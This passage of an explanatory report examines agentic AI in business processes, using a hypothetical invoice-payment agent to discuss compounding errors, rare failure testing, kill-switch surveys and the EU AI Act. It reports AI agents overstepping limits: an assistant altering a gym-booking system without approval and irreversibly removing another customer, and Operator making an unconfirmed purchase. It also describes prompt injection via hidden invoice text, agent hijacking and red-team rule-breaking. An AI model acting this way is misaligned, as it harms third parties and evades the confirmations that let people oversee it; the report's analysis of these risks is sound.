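# Agentic AI in connected business processes: governance, failure testing, kill switches and fallback

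## How an agent in a business process differs from a model that gives one answer

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own it can answer a question or draft a letter, and a person then decides what to do with the result. An agent is a language model placed in software that lets it choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. In a firm, those actions may include reading mail, changing customer records, ordering goods and paying bills, and the agent may take many of them in a row without anyone approving each one. "Agentic AI" is the usual name for such systems.

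*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, draws much the same distinction. Generative AI makes text, images or other content for people to use. Agentic AI connects a model to other software so that the system can plan and act without continuous human intervention. Someone may catch a mistake in a draft before it is used, but an agent may already have made a wrong payment by the time anyone checks.

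### The agent loop

The software around the model is the harness. It holds the agent's instructions, runs its loop and passes its requests to tools, meaning the other systems that the agent can use. One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The firm sets a goal, such as processing the invoices that arrive in a certain mailbox, and the harness sends the model that goal together with written instructions and a list of tools.
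2. The model produces either a final answer or a request to use one of the tools, with the details filled in.
3. The harness passes the request to the system concerned. This is a tool call: a request by the agent to another system, to read something or to change it.
4. The system returns a result, which may be a supplier's record, a confirmation or an error message. Sometimes nothing comes back at all.
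5. The harness adds the result to the text that the model has received so far (its context) and sends everything to the model again, which produces the next request.

The loop ends when the model produces a final answer, the harness reaches a limit, or a person stops it. The model only produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into tool calls, so the model never interacts directly with the purchasing system or the bank. An effect is a change that a tool call makes in another system, such as sending a payment or altering a record.

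The agent also relies on this text, and on any notes the harness keeps, to track its progress through a job. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a paper on agents that work through long tasks, says that a record of progress must contain the requirements, the actions completed, the things produced and the facts discovered. Agents often fail to keep this record accurate, which can lead them to repeat or skip steps.

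In a hypothetical example, a firm's agent handles 400 supplier invoices a day, and each invoice needs 12 tool calls across four systems.

| Call | System | Request | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mail | Open the message and the attached invoice | Read |
| 2 | Supplier records | Find the supplier | Read |
| 3 | Supplier records | Fetch the bank account on file | Read |
| 4 | Purchasing | Find the purchase order | Read |
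| 5 | Purchasing | Fetch the delivery record | Read |
| 6 | Payments | Search for an earlier payment of the same invoice | Read |
| 7 | Purchasing | Record the invoice against the order | Change |
| 8 | Supplier records | Update the supplier's details from the invoice | Change |
| 9 | Payments | Create the payment | Change |
| 10 | Payments | Release the payment | Change |
| 11 | Purchasing | Mark the order as paid | Change |
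| 12 | Mail | Send the supplier a payment notice | Change |

That makes 4,800 tool calls a day, half of which change something. The payments go out at two a minute and average €2,000, so the day's run takes 200 minutes and pays out €800,000.

### Drafts, fixed rules and agents

Now suppose the firm uses the same model only to draft replies to suppliers who ask when they will be paid. The model writes one reply, and nothing happens until a clerk reads it and presses send. If 1% of drafts are wrong, 400 drafts contain four bad ones, and a clerk reads each of them before it goes out. Clerks also miss errors, but the firm didn't have to design this check because it is already part of the work.

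Fixed-rule automation is older, and it is closer to an agent in that it acts without a person reviewing each action first. A typical rule pays an invoice if the amount matches the purchase order to within a small tolerance, and otherwise queues it for a person. A badly written rule can make many wrong payments. But a programmer wrote every branch, the same invoice with the same records always takes the same branch, and a tester can check the branches one by one.

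An agent chooses its next call based on what it has just read. This lets it handle an invoice in an unfamiliar layout, or a supplier's email explaining that half the goods will come in March, but it also means that nobody knows every possible path in advance. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an agent may act differently on prompts that appear identical, because of randomness in the model and small differences in context. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of later behavior for an agent than for a fixed rule.

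An agent combines a language model's flexibility with automation's ability to act unattended, and a firm that needs only one of these can buy it for less. The same guide asks organisations to consider other ways of handling repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes. A fixed rule is probably enough for invoices that match their orders exactly, so the case for an agent depends on the invoices that don't.

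### What changes for the firm

An agent's errors become inputs to its later steps. Suppose that at call 4 it finds two similar purchase orders and picks the wrong one. Every later step can be sensible given that choice and still be wrong. The agent checks the delivery record for the wrong order, records the invoice against it and marks it as paid, while the right order stays open. When the invoice that belongs to the closed order arrives the next week, it looks like a duplicate. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentRewind* that an early error can spread through both the agent's context and the state of the systems around it. Correcting only one leaves the error in the other. Their remedy saves matching checkpoints of both, so that the agent can return to an earlier point and try again. This works in an environment that the software controls, but a firm cannot restore the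 records at its supplier's bank to an earlier state.

An agent's actions also take effect before anyone reads its output. At two payments a minute, a person checking every payment before release would have 30 seconds for each and would have to keep that up for more than three hours. Guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says that problems are harder to spot when actions happen faster than people can review them, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. A confirmation step helps only if the agent cannot bypass it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes an incident in which OpenAI's agent Operator made an unauthorised purchase without the required user confirmation. Even after someone notices a fault, payments continue until a stop takes effect.

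An agent can also combine powers that firms usually keep separate. Many firms don't let a clerk who can change a supplier's bank details also release payments, so that fraud takes two people. An agent that makes all 12 calls needs credentials for all four systems, so it holds both powers unless the firm splits the credentials up. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical case much like the invoice agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. The invoice agent could cause a similar result without an attacker, simply by misreading a document. If it copies one wrong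 digit of a bank account from a poor scan at call 8 and uses the updated record at call 9, nobody else checks the change before the money is sent. A check digit in the account number may catch the error, but the agent's permissions won't stop it because they allow both steps.

Some of an agent's actions cannot be undone. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a small case reported by ABC News, in which an AI assistant changed a gym-booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it.

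*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls were irreversible. This is weak evidence about accounts departments, because almost half of the calls were for software engineering and Claude itself classified them, without full sight of what happened downstream. In the invoice example, two of the 12 calls, or about 17%, count as irreversible because they release the payment and send the notice. A firm can sometimes recover a payment, but usually only if the recipient or the recipient's bank cooperates. The other four changes are entries in the firm's own systems, which staff can correct if they find them before somebody else relies on them.

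Finally, responsibility for one invoice is split among several departments and outside suppliers. Purchasing owns the orders, accounts payable owns the invoices, the treasury owns the bank connection and IT issues the credentials. One outside company supplies the model and another may supply the harness. When a payment goes wrong, each of them can show that its own part worked. The Australian Signals Directorate describes how fragmented logs and a long chain of small decisions make it hard to find which component caused an error when several agents approve payments together. A single agent working across four systems with separate logs creates a milder version of this problem.

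An agent's behaviour can also change because a supplier changes its model, whereas a fixed rule changes only when the firm edits it. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams that run agents and learned that a newer model can break a working agent, because the agent's prompts and checks fit the old model's behaviour. Some teams therefore keep the old model running alongside the new one.

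### The compounding calculation

If an agent gets each of the 12 steps right 99% of the time, the chance that it gets all 12 right is 0.99^12 = 0.886. This means 11.4% of invoices, or about 45 of the 400 each day, contain at least one error. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 0.999^12 = 0.988, and about 5 invoices a day contain an error. The model that only drafted replies, also with 99% accuracy, produced four bad drafts, and someone read each of them.

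The formula gives every error the same weight, but the agent's error on an invoice can be anything from putting a note in the wrong field to paying €2,000 to a stranger.

According to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), a model that succeeds at each step with probability p succeeds at t steps in a row with probability p^t. Its success rate therefore falls to s after roughly ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a flawless run drops to one half after 69 steps, and at 99.9% it does so after 693. Sinha and colleagues see this as mostly good news, because a small gain in accuracy per step greatly increases the length of task a model can finish. They note that the formula assumes every step has the same accuracy, independent of the others, and that the model never corrects itself. Real agents violate these assumptions in ways that can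 raise or lower their success rate.

The figure of 45 invoices a day assumes that errors at different steps are independent. With a 1% error rate at every step, the share of invoices containing an error could be anywhere from 1% (4 a day), if the errors always fall on the same invoices, to 12% (48 a day), if no two errors fall on the same invoice. The figure of 45 is therefore close to the maximum. Some clustering is likely, because a blurred scan makes several steps hard at once, so the true count could be a good deal lower, with several mistakes in each bad invoice.

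The figure can rise far above 48 only if the steps themselves become less accurate than 99%. Sinha and colleagues show how this can happen. They gave models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best performer in that experiment, Qwen3-32B answering without writing out its reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. The researchers then inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns at a chosen rate and measured accuracy on turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did. Larger models without written reasoning had the same weakness.

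Whether a mistake by the invoice agent can affect later invoices depends on its harness. If every invoice starts with a fresh context, a mistake can lead to further errors only on the same invoice, so the number of bad invoices stays the same, assuming that 99% is the accuracy when nothing has gone wrong yet. If the agent works through the whole morning's post in one long session, a mistake on the third invoice can make mistakes on the two-hundredth more likely.

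In the same paper, Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering kept a stable accuracy on turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This is somewhat reassuring, but adding up numbers from a dictionary is much simpler than accounts payable, and Sinha and colleagues call success at their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

An agent that notices at call 5 that it made a mistake at call 4 can still go back and correct it, and the mistake then does no harm. But *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long-running agents, finds that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without an outside signal, and that trying to do so can make things worse. In one comparison it describes, the strongest model, which was right 94% of the time, repaired 16.7% of its own errors, while a weaker model, right 66% of the time, repaired 26.8%.

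A business process has plenty of outside signals that can alert an agent to its errors. The purchasing system can reject an invoice that exceeds its order, and the bank can reject an account number that does not exist. If such checks caught nine in ten errors and the agent then corrected them, a step accuracy of 99% would in effect rise to 99.9%, and the 45 bad invoices would fall to 5. The firm would have to catch the errors before call 10, though.

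Toby Ord (2025) also tested the formula against measured results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. He showed that a constant risk of failure per minute (counted in the time a human would need for the task) fitted the success rates of agents on a set of research-engineering tasks. The risk compounds as it does in the formula, but over minutes instead of steps. Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he explains that Gus Hamilton did an analysis that let the risk vary over the course of a task, and for every model the risk fell as the task went on.

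Compared with a constant risk of failure, a declining risk predicts less success on short tasks and more on long ones. For example, if an agent completes tasks of a certain length half the time, constant risk predicts 93% success on a task one tenth as long. Declining risk, with the typical value that Hamilton found, predicts 84%. On a task ten times as long, constant risk predicts 0.1% and declining risk about 6%. Processing an invoice is a short task, so the constant-risk model overestimates the invoice agent's success rate.

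Ord cautions that the two curves fit the data about equally well, but their estimates of the longest task an agent can finish 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20. Accounts payable needs at least that level of reliability. A published chart can't establish whether an agent reaches it, so the firm has to run the agent on its own invoices and count how often it succeeds.

A test of an agent should also measure more than its average accuracy. Two agents might both get 88.6% of invoices right, but one always fails on the same invoices, say those from a few suppliers with odd layouts, while the other fails at random. The firm can send those suppliers' invoices to a clerk and trust the first agent with the rest. It can't do this with the second agent, because any invoice might fail. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference as outcome consistency, which is the average of (2p − 1)² over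 all tasks, where p is a task's success rate over many runs. The first agent scores 1, and the second, with p at 0.886 for every invoice, scores about 0.6.

### How long deployed agents run

The agent described above makes 12 calls with no person in between, but most agents in use have run fewer steps before a person intervened. Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners between July and October 2025 and identified 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 systems with an answer to this question, 68% ran at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than 5. The study's 20 interviews also showed limited autonomy. Sixteen teams had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance, and only one let its agent explore freely, in an isolated test environment. Others gave their agents read-only access, or an interface that hid the details of the live systems.

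The invoice agent is slightly more autonomous than the typical system of 2025, if one step in the survey corresponds roughly to one tool call. The teams named reliability as their biggest difficulty, which was a reason to keep people closely involved. Of those that described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on human checking. The sample leans towards the researchers' own professional networks, and Pan and colleagues ask readers to treat it as evidence about practice rather than a fixed estimate of how common each practice is.

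Anthropic measured how long its programming agent, Claude Code, works before it stops. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. New users let the agent proceed without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they had moved from approving each action to watching for problems.

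A programmer with the work open on a screen can watch an agent this way more easily than an accounts department with 400 invoices can. In Anthropic's data on other companies' agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. One likely explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply.

By August 2026, programming agents could work for hours on a single project, according to *LongHorizon-Harness*, which adds that the ability to take on longer tasks does not by itself make an agent reliable in carrying them out. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two sets of tasks, and scored consistency, robustness and predictability separately from accuracy. Accuracy rose clearly over the period, but reliability improved only a little. A better accuracy score for the newest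 model is therefore not a good reason for a firm to give its agent more autonomy.

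## Why failure testing is rarely done

Failure testing means deliberately creating faults or emergencies to see what an agent, its controls and the staff do. A firm might test what its agent does when the bank stops replying halfway through a payment, or whether anyone in accounts payable knows how to stop the agent. Running the agent on a month of old invoices shows only how often it gets an ordinary invoice right.

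No one seems to have directly counted the firms that test their agents for failure. The test files of open-source agents, interviews with teams that run agents, and surveys of managers give some indication, but each measures something slightly different.

### What open-source projects test

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) reviewed 157 agent projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They searched for phrases such as "AI agent" and "coding agent" and kept projects with at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like. Each project also had to use a language model and give it some way to act, such as running commands or calling tools. Reviewers examined the documentation, code, settings and tests, and linked every label to a specific file.

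| Type of test found | Projects | Share of 157 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or red-team-like tests | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt-injection or other adversarial tests | 8 | 5.1% |

A conventional test checks one part of the software, for example whether it reads the amount in a tool call correctly. An evaluation gives the agent a whole task and checks which actions it chooses. A red team acts as an attacker or a careless user. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in something the agent will read, for example adding a line of white text to an invoice to make the agent pay a different account. One project can appear in several rows.

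A few of the tests in these rows come close to being failure tests. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, has one that checks whether the agent recovers when it lacks the permissions it needs, and the coding agent OpenHands has one for a failed attempt to pause its isolated workspace. Dai and colleagues did not count such tests separately, but concluded that tests rarely target failures that unfold over several tool calls.

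The review also found that many projects have a control without a test for it. At least 143 projects required approval or authorisation before sensitive actions, but only 95 had any security or safety test. So at least 48 projects had an approval control and no safety test. Even the larger test counts may overstate how well the projects are tested, because a single weak test was enough for a project to be counted.

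### How much of the code the tests reach

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, looked at fewer projects in more depth. They chose ten widely used agent systems, each with at least 10,000 stars and a set of tests they could run themselves. Requiring runnable tests probably favours well-tested projects.

They concentrated on the parts of the harness that depend on the model's output. In the invoice agent, this would include the code that reads an amount from the model's payment request and decides whether the amount needs approval, but not the code that loads the firm's settings. To find these parts, the researchers wrote a program that starts at each call to the model and traces where the answer goes.

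Then they ran each project's own tests and recorded which lines of this code ran at least once. On average, the tests ran 44.27% of the lines, from about 5% for RD-Agent, a research tool, to 93% for Kimi Code, a programming agent.

A test can run a line of code without checking that it works, so the researchers also used mutation testing. A tool inserts a small bug into the code, such as swapping "more than" for "less than", and runs the tests again. If a test that passed before now fails, the tests have caught the bug. On average, they caught 33.60% of the inserted bugs. About 38% were in code that no test ran, and about 26% were in code that the tests ran without any of them failing.

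The untested code includes much of what an agent needs when something goes wrong. Xiong and colleagues sampled 700 points at which the harness makes a decision based on the model's output. Tests covered every outcome at about a quarter of these points and no outcome at about half. They fully covered 9 of the 51 decisions about recovering from errors, compared with 15 of the 30 about whether a policy allows an action. These numbers are small, but the difference is plausible because a tester can easily set a policy to "yes" or "no", while a recovery decision depends on what has already happened in the run.

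One such decision for the invoice agent is what to do when the payment system returns no confirmation. The harness can check whether the payment exists or send the request again. If nobody has tested this case, the firm may learn that the harness resends the request only when a supplier reports receiving €2,000 twice.

All ten projects relied heavily on scripted stand-ins for the model in their tests. This is a reasonable way to test the harness, but even perfect results wouldn't show how the real model responds to an unexpected error message.

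Untested error handling is an old problem. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (OSDI 2014), Ding Yuan and colleagues studied 198 user-reported failures in five systems that store and process data across many machines. They classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access. In 92% of these, the software detected a non-fatal error but handled it incorrectly. Simple tests of the error-handling code could have exposed the fault in 58% of the catastrophic failures.

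Error-handling code runs rarely, so ordinary use reveals little about whether it works. The systems in Yuan's study contained no language models, so the percentages don't apply to agents. If anything, an agent has more error handling to test, because the harness may pass an error to the model, whose output then determines the next step.

### How teams evaluate agents in use

A bank could have thousands of failure tests and publish none of them, so open-source repositories do not show what firms do privately. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that closed-source and enterprise agents may differ from their sample. Nearly half of the sample were agents for programming and software engineering, and only 14 of the 157 projects were built for another specific field.

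Some firms do have their agents tested privately. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* describes how firms hire Scale AI to attack their agents before launch. Scale AI's staff list about 15 categories of harm, run automated prompts and then try to mislead the agents by hand. In one project for a professional-services firm, they got the agents to break their rules 68% of the time. That figure covers a single client and comes from the company that sells the service. The exercise also tests whether people can talk an agent into misbehaving, not whether the agent copes when a purchasing system goes down.

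Of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 had no benchmark, by which they mean a fixed set of tasks with expected answers. These teams relied on user feedback, live monitoring and A/B testing, in which some users get one version of the agent and the rest get another. The other five teams had built their own benchmarks, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

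The finding that 74% of deployed agents rely on human checking comes from a survey question with 31 respondents, who could choose several methods. On the same question, 52% said they used a language model to judge outputs and 42% said they used fixed rules. Human checking is therefore common among the respondents, but it may not be the main method for every team that uses it.

Having a benchmark does not mean a team has tested for failure, because the benchmark may contain only tasks in which every connected system works. A team without a benchmark may still rehearse outages, but a team that learns mainly from the live system will probably first see how its agent handles an outage during a real outage.

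### What surveys of firms add

Most surveys on this subject come from companies that sell a remedy, and they cover governance or access rather than failure tests. The consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 3,235 senior leaders in August and September 2025 for its *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), half from IT and half from other parts of the business. Only 21% said their organisation had a mature governance model for agentic AI. Deloitte's examples of mature governance are clear limits on what agents may decide alone, real-time monitoring and a full record of the agents' actions. Failure tests are not among them, so a firm could count itself in the 21% without having run one.

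Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026) is more relevant. In October 2026, Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, had the research company Opinion Matters survey 900 senior technology leaders in the United States and Britain. Only 6% said they could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour, the time it takes the invoice agent to send 120 payments worth €240,000.

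The release doesn't include the question's wording, so it is unclear whether respondents had ever timed this or were guessing. Other vendors report very different figures. In *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) from Okta, which sells identity software, 26% of companies could revoke an agent's access within minutes, and 5% could not identify or stop a rogue agent at all. In Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), 32% could automatically detect and contain an action outside an agent's scope within minutes, while 55% needed hours and manual steps.

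One survey found that 26% of firms can revoke access within minutes, while another found that 6% can do so within an hour. These figures are incompatible, so the surveys must have asked different questions or reached different kinds of firms. Even figures from one company can differ widely. In February, Gravitee (2026) reported that 88% of firms had "experienced or suspected" a security or privacy incident involving an agent in the past year. In October, 52% said they had had one. The drop more likely reflects the change in wording than a sudden improvement.

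Managers' beliefs about their controls are also a poor guide to the controls themselves. *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a Cequence Security survey of 202 respondents, all from organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Of these, 94% were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents the minimum.

The 6% is therefore not a reliable estimate. Gravitee also found that 58% of respondents had already needed to revoke an agent's access during a live incident, which may matter more for testing. Some of those firms may well have never tried to revoke access before the incident.

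### Causes with direct evidence

Developers do run into failures, so a lack of problems is unlikely to explain why they rarely test for them. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, classified the difficulties that developers raised in 8,710 online discussions. Trouble ending a task, including endless loops, made up 25.6%, and trouble with tools, such as permission errors, made up 14%.

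Failure testing is rare partly because an agent's outputs vary between runs, so a tester has to repeat each test many times, whereas a fixed rule can be tested in one run. Suppose the invoice agent mishandles a missing payment confirmation 1% of the time. The chance that n independent test runs all miss this error is 0.99^n, so a tester needs 299 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

Testing three kinds of fault at each of the 12 tool calls would take 10,764 runs (36 cases at 299 runs each), which is as many invoices as the agent handles in 27 days. The firm could reasonably start by testing only the step that releases the payment, which would take 897 runs.

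Xiong and colleagues provide some evidence that open-ended outputs lead to less thorough testing. Tests fully covered 43% of the decisions based on the model's tool requests, which follow a fixed format, but only 18% of those based on other content the model generated. They suggest that testers find it harder to list the possible inputs for this other content. This explanation fits the data, but they did not ask the developers why they tested less.

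There is better evidence that realistic test environments are hard to build. Xiong and colleagues compared Kimi Code, which had the best coverage, with OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose agent that had much less. Kimi Code's developers had built reusable test parts, including fake models that follow a script and small local servers that imitate outside services. OpenClaw's tests also used many stand-ins, but without the same shared support, so its developers may have to build a new setup for each situation.

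Pan and colleagues heard similar complaints from teams with agents in use. Seven of the 20 teams had incomplete test coverage and relied on expert review while they built test sets from scratch. Two teams in regulated fields had no public data to use and spent months collecting and labelling their own. Another had different tools for every client, which made a standard benchmark impractical.

For the invoice agent, a realistic test needs a matching order, delivery record, supplier account and invoice across four systems, and someone has to restore the records after each run. Neither study measured what it costs a firm to copy its purchasing and payment systems, so the claim that this is too expensive is plausible but remains an inference.

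Some failure testing is cheap, though. Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester, a program that uses a language model to write tests for the harness. It found 122 bugs in recent versions of the agents they studied, 88 of them previously unknown, for about $82 in total. That figure excludes the work of the people who inspected the failed tests and reported the bugs. The cost of copying whole systems may explain why firms don't rehearse a failed payment run from end to end, but it is a poor reason to leave the harness's error handling untested.

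### Causes inferred from circumstances

The remaining causes are plausible. There is evidence that these conditions exist, but not that they lead firms to skip failure tests.

Xiong and colleagues observe that the usual benchmarks measure whether an agent finishes a job and don't examine the software inside it. A developer who wants a higher score therefore has little reason to work on what happens after a lost reply. The direct effect on firms is probably modest, since three quarters of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed didn't use a benchmark. But firms also put completed work first when they judge success. In the survey of deployed agents, 80% of respondents named productivity as a reason for building the agent, and 12% named reducing risk. Firms can easily measure time saved after a few weeks, whereas a failure test is useful only if the failure would otherwise have happened.

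Irreversible actions are hard to test in advance. A firm can test its connection to the bank by sending one cent to an account it owns, but it can't so easily find out whether a stranger's bank would return €2,000. The results of some actions also take a long time to appear. Pan and colleagues mention an insurance agent whose mistakes show up only through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. Giving an agent read-only access avoids the difficulty, but the agent then can't make payments.

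In many firms, nobody owns the whole process. Gravitee found that fewer than one in ten organisations had a named person formally accountable for what their agents do. In a sponsored survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, only 15% said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner. The association also reported, in a survey financed by the vendor Token Security, that 82% of enterprises had agents they did not know about. Firms can't plan tests for those agents. Divided ownership may also prevent tests of known agents, though this link is less certain. For example, the treasury can test the bank connection and purchasing can test its order system, and both tests can pass without anyone checking what the agent does if the order system fails after the bank has accepted a payment. Testing that case requires time and consent from both departments, and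 neither is assigned to do it.

Suppliers may also disclose too little for a firm to plan good tests. Seventeen of the 20 teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues used closed-source models, whose internal workings they could not inspect. A firm can still test such a model from outside, but it may not know when the model will change, how the service behaves under heavy load, or whether the supplier's software automatically repeats requests that time out. Wang and colleagues found that version conflicts and similar problems affected more than 23% of projects, which suggests that test results can go out of date quickly. Neither finding measures how much suppliers disclose, so this cause has the weakest support.

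Deadlines give teams an incentive to launch quickly. A survey by Delinea, which sells access controls, found that 60% of employees had felt pressure to use AI tools with sensitive information without knowing whether they were allowed to. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) reports that 76% had at some point bypassed approval to use such tools on work systems. People who bypass approval to save time would probably skip failure tests too, but the survey did not ask about tests.

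The consequences of a failure may not change these incentives much. In Gravitee's survey, only 25% held a named person responsible after revoking an agent's access in a live incident, and 17% changed nothing. But a project manager who postpones a launch has to explain the delay at the next meeting.

### Whether short runs and human review are enough

A sensible objection to failure testing is that most agents don't need it, because they take only a few steps before a person intervenes. Limiting agents in this way works well in some cases. If an agent only reads records and drafts a bug report for an engineer, a lost reply does little harm beyond a missing report, so an elaborate test programme would waste money.

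However, the number of steps is a poor measure of what can go wrong, because the risk depends on whether a person reviews the work before the agent does something the firm can't undo. The invoice agent releases the payment at call 10. A rule that a person must step in after ten calls would let every payment through and put the check just before the agent marks the order as paid. A limit of nine calls would stop the payment in time.

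Review before each payment also has limits. Suppose the bank carries out a payment but its confirmation gets lost, and the agent asks to release the payment again. The clerk sees a real invoice, a matching order and the right bank account, and approves the second payment. The clerk could catch the duplicate only if the screen also showed the bank's own record, and a failure test is a good way to find out if that record is missing.

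The approval step is also software, and it may not cover every route to an action. Dai and colleagues found that 123 of the 157 projects had a path that might let an action that needs approval in normal use run without it in another mode, such as an automatic one. They present these paths as places to check, not as confirmed faults. To check one, a tester has to try the action in each mode and see whether it goes through without approval.

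Human review is also less common than the objection implies. The human checking in the survey of deployed agents includes experts judging outputs during development, which is different from approving each action in live use. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off and only 49% can audit every action. The 70% may include firms that allow this only for harmless actions, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that a person usually reviews an agent's actions before they take effect.

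The firm could strengthen the objection in the invoice agent's case by having a clerk release payments instead of the agent. It would then need fewer tests of the agent and a few more of the clerk's part. At two payments a minute, one useful test would be to slip a duplicate into the queue in the third hour and see whether anyone stops it.

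## What laws and official guidance require

As of early December 2026, no law seems to require an ordinary company to have or test a kill switch for an agent that pays its invoices. (A kill switch is any mechanism, operated by a person or triggered automatically, that stops an agent from causing further effects.) The binding rules that require something similar cover other activities, mainly hiring, lending and securities trading. Cyber security agencies advise firms to make sure they can interrupt their agents, but the advice is voluntary. The "kill switch" bills that made news in 2026 mostly concern the companies that develop the largest models, and none has become law.

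General laws still apply when a company uses an agent. A company listed in the United States has to assess its internal controls over financial reporting every year, which normally include controls on paying suppliers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a bank has to test the systems behind its critical functions at least once a year. Neither law singles out agents, so the firm and its auditors mostly decide whether these checks include a test of stopping one.

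### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the broadest binding law on the subject, but its duties on testing and stopping AI systems apply only to high-risk ones. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, or if its purpose is listed in Annex III to the Act. In 2026 the EU postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

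Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A firm that uses a system in its work is a deployer, so one that builds a hiring agent for its own use is both a provider and a deployer.

Article 9 requires the provider to test a high-risk system before selling it or putting it into service. The provider must choose the measures and pass marks in advance, and the tests must show that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's other requirements. One of those requirements is the ability to stop the system, so the provider arguably has to test that too. But the Act sets no maximum stopping time and does not require a stop drill, which is a timed test of the kill switch on a working agent that includes checking the connected systems to confirm that the agent's effects have stopped.

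Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure, and the system must then halt "in a safe state". Halting safely could be difficult for an agent. If the invoice agent halts after releasing a payment but before marking the order as paid, nothing more goes wrong for the moment, but the purchasing records no longer match the bank's.

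Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including faults in the systems around them. The measures for this "may include" backup and fail-safe plans, so a provider can choose another way.

Article 26 requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. To suspend an agent, a firm needs to know how to stop it and have another way to do the work, but Article 26 doesn't require the firm to rehearse either. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever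 is lower for smaller firms.

The invoice agent probably falls outside the Act's high-risk rules, because Annex III lists purposes, and paying companies' invoices is not one of them, whatever the amount. The list does include filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, deciding on promotion or dismissal, and assessing whether a person is creditworthy. The Act aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If the invoice agent sends €2,000 to the wrong account, the firm bears most of the loss, whereas an applicant can lose a job because of a hiring agent's mistake and never find out. A firm could therefore use the same model in the same harness to pay invoices and screen applicants, and have high-risk duties only for the screening.

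A system with an Annex III purpose can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and doesn't profile people. Software that files CVs by date may qualify, but an agent that ranks applicants won't. The invoice agent could become high-risk if the firm started paying some suppliers in advance and had the agent judge which sole traders could repay the money. A sole trader is a natural person, so this looks like a credit assessment. Using the agent's records to rate accounts clerks' performance would raise a similar problem under the employment heading. A deployer that changes a system's purpose in this way also takes on the provider's duties.

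### The precedent in algorithmic trading

Securities trading is the clearest example of regulators requiring firms to control and stop their own software. The best-known failure was at Knight Capital, an American brokerage firm. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in an October 2013 order.

Knight used an automated router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When orders carrying the flag reached the missed server on 1 August, Power Peg started up. It should have stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that tracked how much of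 the order had been filled and hadn't retested the function.

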